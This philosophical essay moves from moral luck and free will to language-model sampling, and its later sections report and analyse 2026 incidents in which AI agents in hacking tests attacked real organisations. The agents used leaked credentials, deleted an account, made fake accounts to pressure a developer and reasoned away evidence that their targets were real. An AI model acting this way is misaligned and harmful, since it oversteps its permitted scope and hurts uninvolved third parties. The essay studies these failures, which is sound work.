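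Across the twelve conditions in the three studies, average ratings of intention and causation had a correlation of 0.98. But this doesn't show that people judge causation first and infer intention from it. Quillien estimates that causal judgements account for 45 to 64 per cent of the main effects, but the method used assumes this order. Quillien also acknowledges that the evidence is mostly correlational.

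The studies show that most people will call a killing intentional even when it had only a one in ten chance of success. This counts against denying that the worker's killing was intentional, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. But nobody asked the participants whether the outcome was up to the agent or how much she was to blame. On Kittle's analysis, Joan has the same power over Bill's death as over the arrow's path, and neither is up to her. The difference in the ratings doesn't count against this analysis, because people can judge intention by something other than the agent's power. Even if the participants had judged what was up to Joan, their answers would show how people use the phrase "up to", not whether responsibility requires the power it describes.

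### The boss who survived

Now suppose a second worker hides the same amount of material in another office, for the same reason and with the same chance of success, and his boss survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* entry (2004) calls luck in how things turn out resultant luck, one of four kinds that Thomas Nagel distinguished. Such luck creates a problem because these claims all seem plausible but can't all be true:

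1. We should not judge two people differently if the only differences between them are due to factors beyond their control.
2. The only difference between the workers is how much radiation the material gave off, with its effect on their bosses, and this was beyond their control.
3. The worker who killed his boss is more to blame than the one who didn't.

Michael Zimmerman rejects the third claim. He distinguishes the scope of someone's responsibility, meaning what they are responsible for, from its degree, meaning how responsible they are. In his view, the first worker is to blame for more things than the second, because only the first is to blame for a death. But they are equally blameworthy, because it was up to each of them whether to take the chance, and both took it. Zimmerman can therefore agree with Kittle that the first worker is responsible for the killing, while denying that this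 makes him any worse than the second.

The same reasoning applies if the workers don't know that their odds differ. Suppose both expect a 90 per cent chance of death, but a supplier has diluted one man's material so much that the real chance is 0.01 per cent. The dilution was beyond his control, so on Zimmerman's view he is as much to blame as the other man. But the dilution also reduces his control over the killing, so two men can be equally blameworthy even if the killing was up to only one of them.

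Zimmerman (1987), in *Luck and moral responsibility*, rejects an argument that nobody is responsible for any event. The argument is that people are responsible for an event only if it isn't a matter of luck, and that every event is a matter of luck. Zimmerman replies that this confuses restricted control with complete control. If restricted control over an event is enough to keep it from being a matter of luck, then some events aren't a matter of luck. If complete control is needed, then people can be responsible for events that are a matter of luck.

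Many people still feel that the killer is worse. One explanation is that we seldom know exactly what someone intended, and success is some evidence that he was serious. That is a poor reason to condemn the first worker more than the second, since the decay of atoms had nothing to do with either man's resolve, but people may make the inference anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery in which people who compared two agents, one of whom caused more harm by luck, tended to find them equally blameworthy. Among people who read about only one agent, those who read about the more harmful one assigned more blame, almost entirely because they thought he had been more negligent. This gives Zimmerman some support, but as the entry notes, explaining our intuitions doesn't settle who is to blame.

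Zimmerman's view becomes harder to accept when luck affects what someone does as well as what results. In his example, which Hanna (2012) discusses in *Moral Luck Defended*, George shoots his target. Georg would have fired too, but a truck blocked his line of sight. Zimmerman thinks Georg is as blameworthy as George, even though there is nothing Georg is to blame for. If it is only 99 per cent likely that Georg would have killed his target, Zimmerman thinks either Georg is 99 per cent as responsible as George, or there is a 99 per cent chance that he is equally responsible.

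Hanna objects that Georg might get a clear view and decide not to shoot. He would then obviously not be 99 per cent as responsible as a murderer, even though he had been likely to shoot all along. The objection doesn't help the second worker, because he had his opportunity and took it.

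## An answer sampled by a language model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, including what it has already written. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the system usually picks the next token with a random draw as simple as the one in Bishop's button with its red and green lights. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

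### Scores, temperature and the draw

The usual formula is softmax. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*, the probability of drawing it is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

Here exp(*x*) means e, about 2.72, raised to the power *x*, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, a positive number that controls how much the differences between scores matter.

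Suppose a visitor asks a museum's chatbot whether the museum opens on Mondays, which it doesn't. The chatbot has written "On Mondays the museum is", and only two tokens have a real chance of coming next: "closed", with a score of 5, and "open", with a score of 3. If we divide one probability by the other, the sum cancels and leaves exp(2/*T*), so the odds depend only on the two-point gap and the temperature:

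| Temperature | Odds in favour of "closed" | Probability of "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.6 to 1 | 98 per cent |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88 per cent |
| 2 | 2.7 to 1 | 73 per cent |

The operator, meaning the company or developer that runs the model, usually sets the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the chatbot will wrongly tell about 12 visitors in 100 that the museum is open. If the operator lowers the temperature to 0.5, the number falls to about 2 in 100, and at a temperature of 2 it rises to about 27. The model and the score it gives each of the two tokens are the same in all three cases.

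The operator can change how often the model gives each answer by changing the temperature, but the token with the higher score is more probable at every temperature. As *T* falls towards zero, that token becomes practically certain, and as *T* rises, the odds approach even.

Operators can also restrict the draw, and *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) lists several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-*k* sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. At a temperature of 1, "closed" has a probability of 0.88, so with a threshold of 0.9 the chatbot could still write "open". With a threshold of 0.5, "closed" exceeds the threshold by itself, so the chatbot would get this question right every time.

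Even an unrestricted draw is usually not random in the way Bishop's device is. Computers typically calculate random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. Someone who knew the seed and the scores could work out the next token in advance. But the model computes its scores without access to the seed, so it can't use the seed, just as Tom couldn't use the sealed envelope when he picked a lottery ticket.

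### Was the drawn answer up to the model?

"The model" can mean the network that computes the scores or the whole system, which also makes the draw. The network finishes its work before the draw, so relative to the network, the token is like the flash that follows the press of a button. But the draw happens inside the whole system, just as the randomising happens inside Clara's head. List (2025) takes the second approach in *Can AI systems have free will?*, arguing that if an AI system had free will, that free will would belong to the system as a whole and not to the computer, just as a person has free will and the person's brain does not.

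If the draw is part of the system, the system's reliability depends on a setting that the operator chooses. That alone doesn't make the answer the operator's. A patient with a tremor may write more neatly after a nurse increases the dose of a drug, but the patient is still doing the writing.

Shepherd measures control against a plan. Suppose the chatbot has a plan to tell visitors the correct opening hours, though some philosophers would deny that it has one. Its control over giving the right answer is 0.88 at a temperature of 1, slightly below the success rate of the best free-throw shooters, and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5, which is above it. On this view, telling a visitor that the museum is closed may well be up to the system. If it answers "open" instead, it has failed to carry out its plan, as a good player does when he misses a free throw.

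The two answers also differ under List's approach to explanation. List notes that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The chatbot's information about the museum explains why it wrote "closed" and not "open". But if it writes "open", it has the same information and the same goal, and only the draw explains the difference.

Sometimes the system has no plan that the draw could depart from. Suppose the visitor asks which of two paintings to see first, and the scores for the two titles are equal. The draw then settles which painting the chatbot recommends, much as chance seemed to settle whether Clara turned her key. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the chatbot will probably praise whichever painting it recommended. The visitor may take this praise for the reason behind the recommendation, although the chatbot would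 have praised the other painting just as readily if the draw had gone the other way.

### Draws that change the wording and draws that change the answer

All but the shortest answers take many draws, and most of these hardly matter. For example, it makes no difference to the visitor whether the museum is "closed" or "shut". We say a draw changes only the wording if the chance of each final answer is the same whichever token is drawn. Fifty such draws, each between two equally likely synonyms, allow more than a quadrillion wordings. The chatbot is unlikely ever to repeat a wording, but it gives the same opening hours each time.

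Some draws affect the answer before the text mentions it. Suppose the chatbot begins with "Good news!" in 4 runs out of 100. After that opening, it has a 10 per cent chance of writing that the museum is closed, compared with 95 per cent after any other opening. Its overall chance of giving the right answer is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.10, or about 92 per cent. In most runs that begin with "Good news!", the visitor gets the wrong answer because of a draw between two ways of starting a message.

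A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. One run may begin with the museum's list of opening hours and another with public holidays, and in a third the model may misread the list and then correct the mistake. These texts differ from almost the first token, but all of them can end with "closed". The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end with it, so it can be close to 1 even though each text is extremely improbable.

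Developers can increase this effect by running a model several times and taking the most frequent answer, which is called self-consistency. If the chatbot answers the Monday question five times at a temperature of 1, and the runs are independent, the majority will be right nearly 99 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 2, it will be right about 88 per cent of the time, the same as a single answer at a temperature of 1. But voting only strengthens the model's existing tendency. If each run were right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of five would be right only about 32 per cent of the time.

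A system can therefore have a good deal of control over its final answer and almost none over how it gets there. But reliability alone is not enough for control. Shepherd's angel, for example, falls whichever way it moves. Similarly, a chatbot that replied "closed" to every question would always be right about Mondays, when the museum is closed, so we also have to ask about Tuesdays to find out whether its answer depends on the opening hours. Even a chatbot that gets both days right may sometimes do so by luck. Suppose that in one run it confuses Monday with Sunday, then misreads Sunday's hours and concludes that the museum is closed. On Shepherd's test, this success would be deviant, because most pairs of mistakes like these don't cancel out.

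### Does Keshet's argument depend on randomness?

Keshet denies that any of this amounts to choosing, even when a model generates several explanations and selects the most frequent. On Keshet's view, this is statistical selection, because the model doesn't understand the explanations as competing reasons or endorse one as its own conclusion. The main argument is about responsibility:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, which means that an agent's actions express commitments it can answer for.
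2. An agent can bear commitments only if it has intrinsic intentionality and is capable of self-attributed action.
3. Agency of this kind is a form of free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, which include most language models, lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, so they lack this free will.
5. So transformer-based systems are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

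"Intentionality" here means being about something, not acting on purpose. A state's intentionality is intrinsic if the state has meaning for whoever is in it. Someone who wrongly believes there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is merely faulty, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Self-attributed action means taking an action as one's own, as when someone admits to having broken a promise.

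None of the five lines mentions randomness. Keshet discusses it because some people might think a chatbot chooses among alternatives when one prompt can produce different outputs, and replies that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". This is convincing, but the conclusion would be the same without randomness. Under greedy decoding, the chatbot always writes "closed", and by Keshet's argument it would still not be responsible for anything. A person can also commit to a randomly selected option, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two hotels, booking the one it selects and standing by the booking. So the argument depends on line 4.

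Keshet supports line 4 partly by describing how models are trained. They learn to predict the next token in text that people wrote, and this objective encodes statistical regularities, not understanding or truth. Keshet adds that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of learning to predict existing text, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. This can make a model reach the same answer more reliably across draws, but it doesn't obviously give the model commitments.

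Training a system to predict tokens may also give it capacities that aren't part of the objective. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a language model might develop beliefs because beliefs would help it predict tokens. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times. Keshet could accept these findings and still deny that the states mean anything to the model, because Keshet thinks no functional organisation is enough by itself to give them meaning.

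Another part of the case is the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad formulated in 1990. If a system learns symbols only from their relations to other symbols, it is hard to see how they could mean anything to it. Many current models also process images and sound, but Keshet cites studies in which text dominated the models' output and they underused the other inputs. If the problem is underuse, better use of images would reduce it, so this part of the argument depends on how well particular systems work.

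Keshet also allows that physical processes may produce intrinsic intentionality in people. The argument therefore has to identify something that brains have and language models lack. Describing the small mechanical steps by which a model computes its output isn't enough, because, as List points out, quoting Daniel Dennett, a person is also made of cells that are each a mindless mechanism.

As evidence that language models lack self-attributed action, Keshet describes a model that asserts in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justifies breaking them. Keshet holds that the model can't reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. Sampling makes such conflicts easy to produce, because two runs of the same prompt may disagree. But people contradict themselves too, and this evidence would be weaker if a model answered consistently across runs and withdrew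 one of two conflicting statements when a user pointed them out. Keshet would probably call the withdrawal a simulation of commitment. In that case the contradiction gives line 4 little support, because no pattern of answers could count against line 4.

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, finds a related objection in the work of the philosopher Charles Taylor. Taylor holds that agents have purposes of their own, whereas a computer's purpose comes from its users. A computer calculates the payroll only because someone uses it for that, and if someone else ran the same program tomorrow to calculate the digits of pi, it would be doing that instead. Dai thinks this applies to language models however capable they become, even when a developer trains one to judge its own answers against written principles, because people wrote the principles.

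*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) starts from a different account of responsibility, which emphasises responsiveness to reasons and alignment with values. Keshet also accepts that free will depends on responding to reasons and doesn't need indeterminism, but holds that a model must recognise reasons as reasons. If we tell the chatbot that the museum now opens on Mondays, its answer will change. Whether this counts as responding to a reason depends on whether recognising a reason takes more than changing the answer.

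### List's three conditions

List gives three conditions and holds that an AI system has free will if and only if it meets all of them:

- **Intentional agency:** it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its intentional states are the difference-making causes of its actions.

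To decide whether a system meets the conditions, we ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to think it does. A chess computer doesn't meet them, even though we could describe it as choosing the move it rates highest. We can explain its play equally well by a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next, without mentioning choice. List would attribute free will only where an explanation in terms of choice is clearly better.

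A description of a system's beliefs and goals leaves out most of what is happening in its circuits, so several actions may be possible given that description even if the full state of the circuits allows only one. List thinks possibility at the level of beliefs and goals is the kind that matters. On this account, a system's alternatives don't come from the random draw, and even a chatbot with greedy decoding might have them. List also thinks a choice can be predictable and still be up to the person who makes it, like his own choice to order a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants because he avoids alcohol.

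Someone who thinks an agent's alternatives must be open given everything about the agent will not accept this. They would say that leaving out the details makes the system's behaviour harder to predict but doesn't give it the power to do anything else. List replies that the best explanations of human behaviour also treat people as having options, whatever the state of their neurons. If he is right, the same objection would threaten human free will in a deterministic world.

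Randomness causes more trouble for the third condition. For a mental state to be the difference-making cause of an action, List requires two things to be true:

1. Without that state, the agent would not perform the action.
2. With that state, the agent would also perform the action in other similar circumstances.

Suppose the relevant state is the chatbot's belief, if it has one, that the museum is closed on Mondays. Similar circumstances presumably include other random draws. At a temperature of 1, the chatbot would fail to write "closed" in about 12 out of 100 draws. On a strict interpretation of the second requirement, it lacks control over its answer whenever "open" has any chance of being drawn. But on that interpretation, an excellent free-throw shooter who sometimes misses would also lack control. List says that control varies from system to system and that free will may come in degrees.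 If so, an operator can change how well a system meets one of the conditions for free will by changing the temperature.

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, uses List's three conditions to argue that current AI systems have free will, which List himself doesn't claim. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, Martela's 2025 paper discusses Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictitious assassin drone. Such agents combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans. They set their own goals, divide them into steps and adjust their tactics to what happens. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain what both agents do is to assume that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

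An agent that can sample a new plan when one fails is a better candidate for control than a chatbot that answers once, just as the householder had more control over the light when he had time to keep flipping the worn switch. But Spitenik doesn't exist, so it can only illustrate what the theory implies. Even for Voyager, someone may later find a better explanation, though nobody has one today. List's view allows for this, because it takes a successful explanation as evidence, which can be misleading, that a system really has the capacity.

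Martela says these agents have functional free will, and distinguishes it from physical free will, which would require intentions to alter physical chains of causes. List, who holds that free will is not a physical notion, would drop the distinction because it may suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind.

Another doubt is whether a system that waits for instructions does anything by itself. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier suggests reserving the word "agent" for entities that things can be "up to". On this view, chatbots such as ChatGPT were not agents in 2023, because a person had to write a suitable prompt and check the result, so the user and the model produced the text together. List compares a system between prompts to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only temporarily dormant. The comparison suits an agent that works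 for hours on one instruction better than a chatbot that writes one sentence.

### Control over a text and responsibility for it

List's conclusion is about choice and control, but moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. List thinks other animals largely lack this capacity, although great apes plausibly have free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela also describes free will as a key but insufficient condition for moral responsibility. Martela adds that responsibility may move from developers to AI agents.

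List can therefore agree with Keshet that today's language models aren't morally responsible. They still disagree about control, because Keshet denies that these models have any reasons-responsive control. Even if Keshet is right, the chatbot's record on Mondays is the same. Control in Shepherd's sense requires a plan, which Keshet would presumably say the chatbot lacks. A system can have control in the engineers' sense, which covers thermostats, without intrinsic intentionality.

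*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* treats List's conditions as necessary but not sufficient for free will. It distinguishes functional autonomy from strong free will, and both from moral responsibility. Strong free will requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. The paper argues that this ability requires consciousness and the emotions that P. F. Strawson connected with holding people responsible, such as resentment and gratitude. On this view, a system could control its answers well and still lack free will.

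Dai asks how far a language model's control extends. In a 2011 book, List and Philip Pettit held that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and has the control needed to choose between them. Dai grants that a language model might arguably meet all three conditions when it produces one text rather than another. But a model doesn't carry out an action by writing that the action is better than another. Its control over single texts also doesn't extend to patterns of harm that emerge across many texts.

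So the chatbot may have considerable control over whether the visitor reads that the museum is closed, but none over whether the doors are locked. If the museum let software carry out the chatbot's text as commands to the locks, however, sampling "open" instead of "closed" could unlock the building.

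## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, so that the model can write the next command. In 2026, several agents broke into the computers of real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents involving Claude, the company's family of language models. In each one, Claude's description of its target left out something that mattered to the people affected by the attack.

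### Four tests that reached the internet

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a secret piece of information called the flag. The instructions described a fictional scenario and said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it with access. The instructions did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise, and the models ran without the filters that normally stop Claude from carrying out cyberattacks.

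| Model | What it mostly took itself to be attacking, by its own account | What it attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated copy of the internet | A real public software repository and a real security company |
| An internal research model | Other contestants' machines in a sealed replica of the internet | Unrelated organisations |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | A real company that had nothing to do with it |
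| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | An unrelated third party |

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package meant for its fictional target to the repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that check whether new packages are dangerous. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

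Opus 4.7 spent most of its session attacking the right machine. When it failed to find the flag there, it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account. The same mistake occurred in four runs. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer finish and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times during the session, but also broke into someone else's machine.

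### Which description was up to the model?

Mythos 5 uploaded the package to a real repository that it called simulated. On Davidson's way of counting acts, uploading the package to the "simulated" repository and uploading it to the real one were a single act. The model could have left the package alone, so if anything was up to it, attacking a real organisation was up to it on the extensional reading. On the intensional reading, that depends on whether the model was aware that it would be attacking one.

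The model had at least some awareness early on that its target might be real. Before it uploaded anything, it wrote that a security check on the repository's website looked like the real internet, and that uploading the package to the real repository would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded, fairly confidently, that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later restarted the model from this point and asked how likely it was that the target was real. In one reply, the model answered 5 per cent.

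If we take that figure at face value, Kittle's analysis implies that it was not up to the model whether it attacked a real organisation, because it was aware only that it might be doing so. But it also knew it could reliably refrain by uploading nothing, so it met Kittle's two requirements for doing something freely. The model attacked freely despite being unsure what it was attacking, just as the plant worker acted freely when he hid radioactive material in his boss's office despite being unsure how the atoms would behave.

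Opus 4.7 may instead have been ignorant that it lacked permission. When Anthropic interrupted copies of its session to ask whether the company was real, it said yes 89 per cent of the time, and when asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. So the attack was up to the model under the description "attacking a real company", but perhaps not under the description "attacking a company without its permission", although the model hardly ever raised the question of permission by itself. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission.

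### Ignorance or recklessness

In criminal law, roughly speaking, a person is reckless if she knowingly takes an unjustified risk and negligent if she fails to notice a risk she should have noticed. A hunter who fires at a shape in the bushes, thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that it is a person, is reckless even though she expects to hit a deer.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first disclosed three of the incidents and described them as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. In September the company withdrew that account and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and to recklessness, which it defines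 as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. That definition doesn't mention awareness, so it leaves open whether the models were also reckless in the legal sense.

The best evidence of bias is that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system but hardly ever did so while it had a task to finish. Anthropic took the results that the model had received from its commands during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of it, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1 per cent of its actions. In 72 per cent it described the results as part of the simulation, and in the rest it ignored the question of whether they were real.

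Anthropic also stopped the session at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to the upload, the model said they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, it said so in almost none. The model acknowledged the risk when it adopted the plan, so the plan looks reckless in the legal sense. The upload looks more like negligence, or like the drunk driver's collision, where the fault lies earlier. But the driver chose to drink, and it is not clear that the model did anything similar to cause its later confidence. Some of the change came from the test software, which condenses a long session into a summary when the session no longer fits in the model's context window. The rate of acknowledgement dropped after one summary and jumped to about 40 per cent after another.

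The model's answers under questioning are evidence that it was not simply ignorant. When it admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. It took back the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated in 56 per cent of these cases, and it stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7 per cent. The copy that had put the chance at 5 per cent called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2 per cent, although nothing had happened in between except the question. We would not think the hunter had learned anything about the bushes if she lowered her estimate when a friend asked why she was about to fire.

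The internal research model took more care. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, but wrongly decided that it wasn't. It interpreted only 31 per cent of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while separate copies shown the same evidence piece by piece interpreted 66 per cent that way. Later it recognised a real company's name and broke off the attack, as a person might on discovering a mistake. But when Anthropic reran the session from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

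### What happens when the evidence changes

The models' ignorance is a weaker excuse if they would have attacked anyway, like the version of Simon who hated the hotel and would gladly have set off its fire alarm. We can only guess what a person would have done with better information, but researchers can test this in a language model by editing the record of the session, running the model again from that point and counting how often it still attacks.

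Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to the upload, with and without edits to the transcript. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of reruns without edits, and in 88 per cent when evidence of a real system was added. It still acted outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time in both conditions. In one rerun, it wrote that the repository looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

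Telling the model outright, in a single line, that the machine was on the public internet had a much larger effect. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. So its ignorance made some difference, although a strong suspicion that the target was real had not stopped it from using that route.

The same method shows that Opus 4.7 was sensitive to something different:

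| What Anthropic added to the record | How often Opus 4.7 continued to interact with the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 per cent |
| Evidence that the company had existed for years | 67 per cent |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23 per cent, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0 per cent |

Opus 4.7 already took the company to be real, so more evidence of this changed nothing. It seems to have attacked because it mistakenly believed it had permission, if we can call that a belief.

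### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A separate incident took place in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI's tests included internet access as standard at the time, so the model had not been connected by mistake. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

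UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge of the project into accepting it. No harm resulted. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model had reasoned that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". But it apparently still took the developers for characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world.

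Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much the misunderstanding mattered. They took the summary of the session from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced words such as "persona", which it had used for the maintainer, with neutral ones. They then made nine versions with between 0 and 16 added clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They ran the model 25 times from each version, for up to 50 turns, while another program made up the results of its commands so that nothing reached the internet. They also asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

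After about four clarifications, the model usually wrote that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16, the model prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 continuations. A true rate of 89 per cent would produce that result only about one time in twenty (0.89<sup>25</sup> ≈ 0.05), so the true rate was probably higher. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in three of 25 continuations.

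This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement was enough to stop the upload. The position of the information may partly explain the difference. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it was the last thing in the record, but in only 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns followed it. AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary of work already under way, and the model had started to act against the maintainer before the summary began. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that people usually give instructions about scope in a message, not in a summary.

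Mythos 5 was the worst case, but five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its behaviour. The mismatch between what models said and did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in just three models.

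The researchers also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios that offered the same opportunity to attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and the others in 8 per cent or fewer. When Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, the reasons in its written reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, whereas other models, such as Claude Opus 5, mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. In Kittle's sense, a model that gives up because it can't open an account has not refrained from attacking, even if the outsider is just as safe.

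### What a rerun can show

A rerun tests whether a piece of information changes what the model does. The attacks continued even when the summary stated that the maintainer was real, so ignorance of that fact is a poor excuse for the original attack. If they had stopped, that would have been good evidence that ignorance explained it. The model seems to have been like the Simon who hates the hotel.

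It doesn't follow that the model knew at the time, since even the spiteful Simon didn't know what the switch did. The rerun shows that the model would attack even when told the truth, but it may still have been entirely mistaken on the original occasion.

Putting a fact into the summary doesn't guarantee that the model accepts it, either. In one of the three continuations with the instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 reasoned about seemingly contradictory statements in the summary. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it also tended to explain the evidence away. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90 per cent of its answers, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was staged, though many human developers use such assistants. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise must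 have a reliable solution and so the designers must control the maintainer, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the situation was simulated. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, and suspect that training may have favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task.

The reruns really were simulations, so a model that says so in a rerun is correct, whereas the same claim was false in the original session. If a model could tell from the invented results that it was in a simulation, the rerun would overstate how readily it attacks real people. Among the models in the 100 scenarios, this problem is worst for GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10 per cent.

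### Beckers's conditions for responsibility

These experiments measure probabilities and choices, and some philosophers and computer scientists have defined responsibility in just those terms. According to Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, an agent who performs an action is responsible for an outcome if:

1. the agent had control over the action;
2. the action caused the outcome; and
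3. the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible for the outcome by acting differently.

Beckers assumes that an AI system meets the first condition, counting any action that results from the correct operation of its program as under its control. This avoids the debates about free will but covers only control over the action. The definition does not address whether the outcome was up to the system, and it relies on the other two conditions to connect the action with the outcome.

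Beckers's causal condition starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together guarantee the effect. When two assassins shoot the same victim at the same instant, each fatal shot forms such a set by itself, so each is a cause. Beckers then defends a refined version that handles indirect causes better.

The third condition is circular as it stands because it defines responsibility in terms of responsibility. Beckers spells it out using the agent's own probability estimates. The agent should minimise the probability of the harmful outcome and, where possible, also the probability that its own action causes it. If the agent could cut the chance of a death from 90 per cent to 10 per cent only by doing something that might itself cause the death, it should do it.

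Mythos 5's upload caused malicious code to run on a stranger's machine. If the model thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the target was real, it expected some risk to strangers from uploading and none from leaving the package alone. It did not choose the safer option, so it meets the third condition. An agent certain that it was in a simulation would not meet that condition.

Used this way, the definition is strict, because even a tiny acknowledged risk is enough to meet its condition. A careful driver who killed someone would also meet it if she could have stayed at home. Beckers therefore treats responsibility as a matter of degree and distinguishes it from blame, which also depends on how good or bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it.

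But under any measure of responsibility that takes the agent's own probabilities as given, the model would be less responsible the more it explained away the evidence. When it argued its estimate down from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, it also reduced the risk it was taking by that estimate. We could avoid this by using the probability that the evidence supported. Separate copies of the model read most of that evidence correctly, so meeting this standard may not require a better system.

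### A test of intention

Being responsible for a harm is different from intending it. In 2024 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a test of intention for AI systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Put simply, an agent intends an outcome if its reason for acting would disappear once that outcome was guaranteed anyway. Harman's sniper shoots at a soldier, knowing that the shot will alert the enemy. He would still fire if something else were certain to alert them, so he does not intend to alert them. But he would have no reason to fire if the soldier were certain to die anyway, so he does intend the death.

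The test can be worked through for the upload with some invented numbers. Suppose the model values getting its code onto the fictional target's machine at 1, the upload has a 30 per cent chance of achieving this, and the effort costs 0.1:

| Situation | Value of uploading | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0 |
| The target is certain to run the code anyway | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 |
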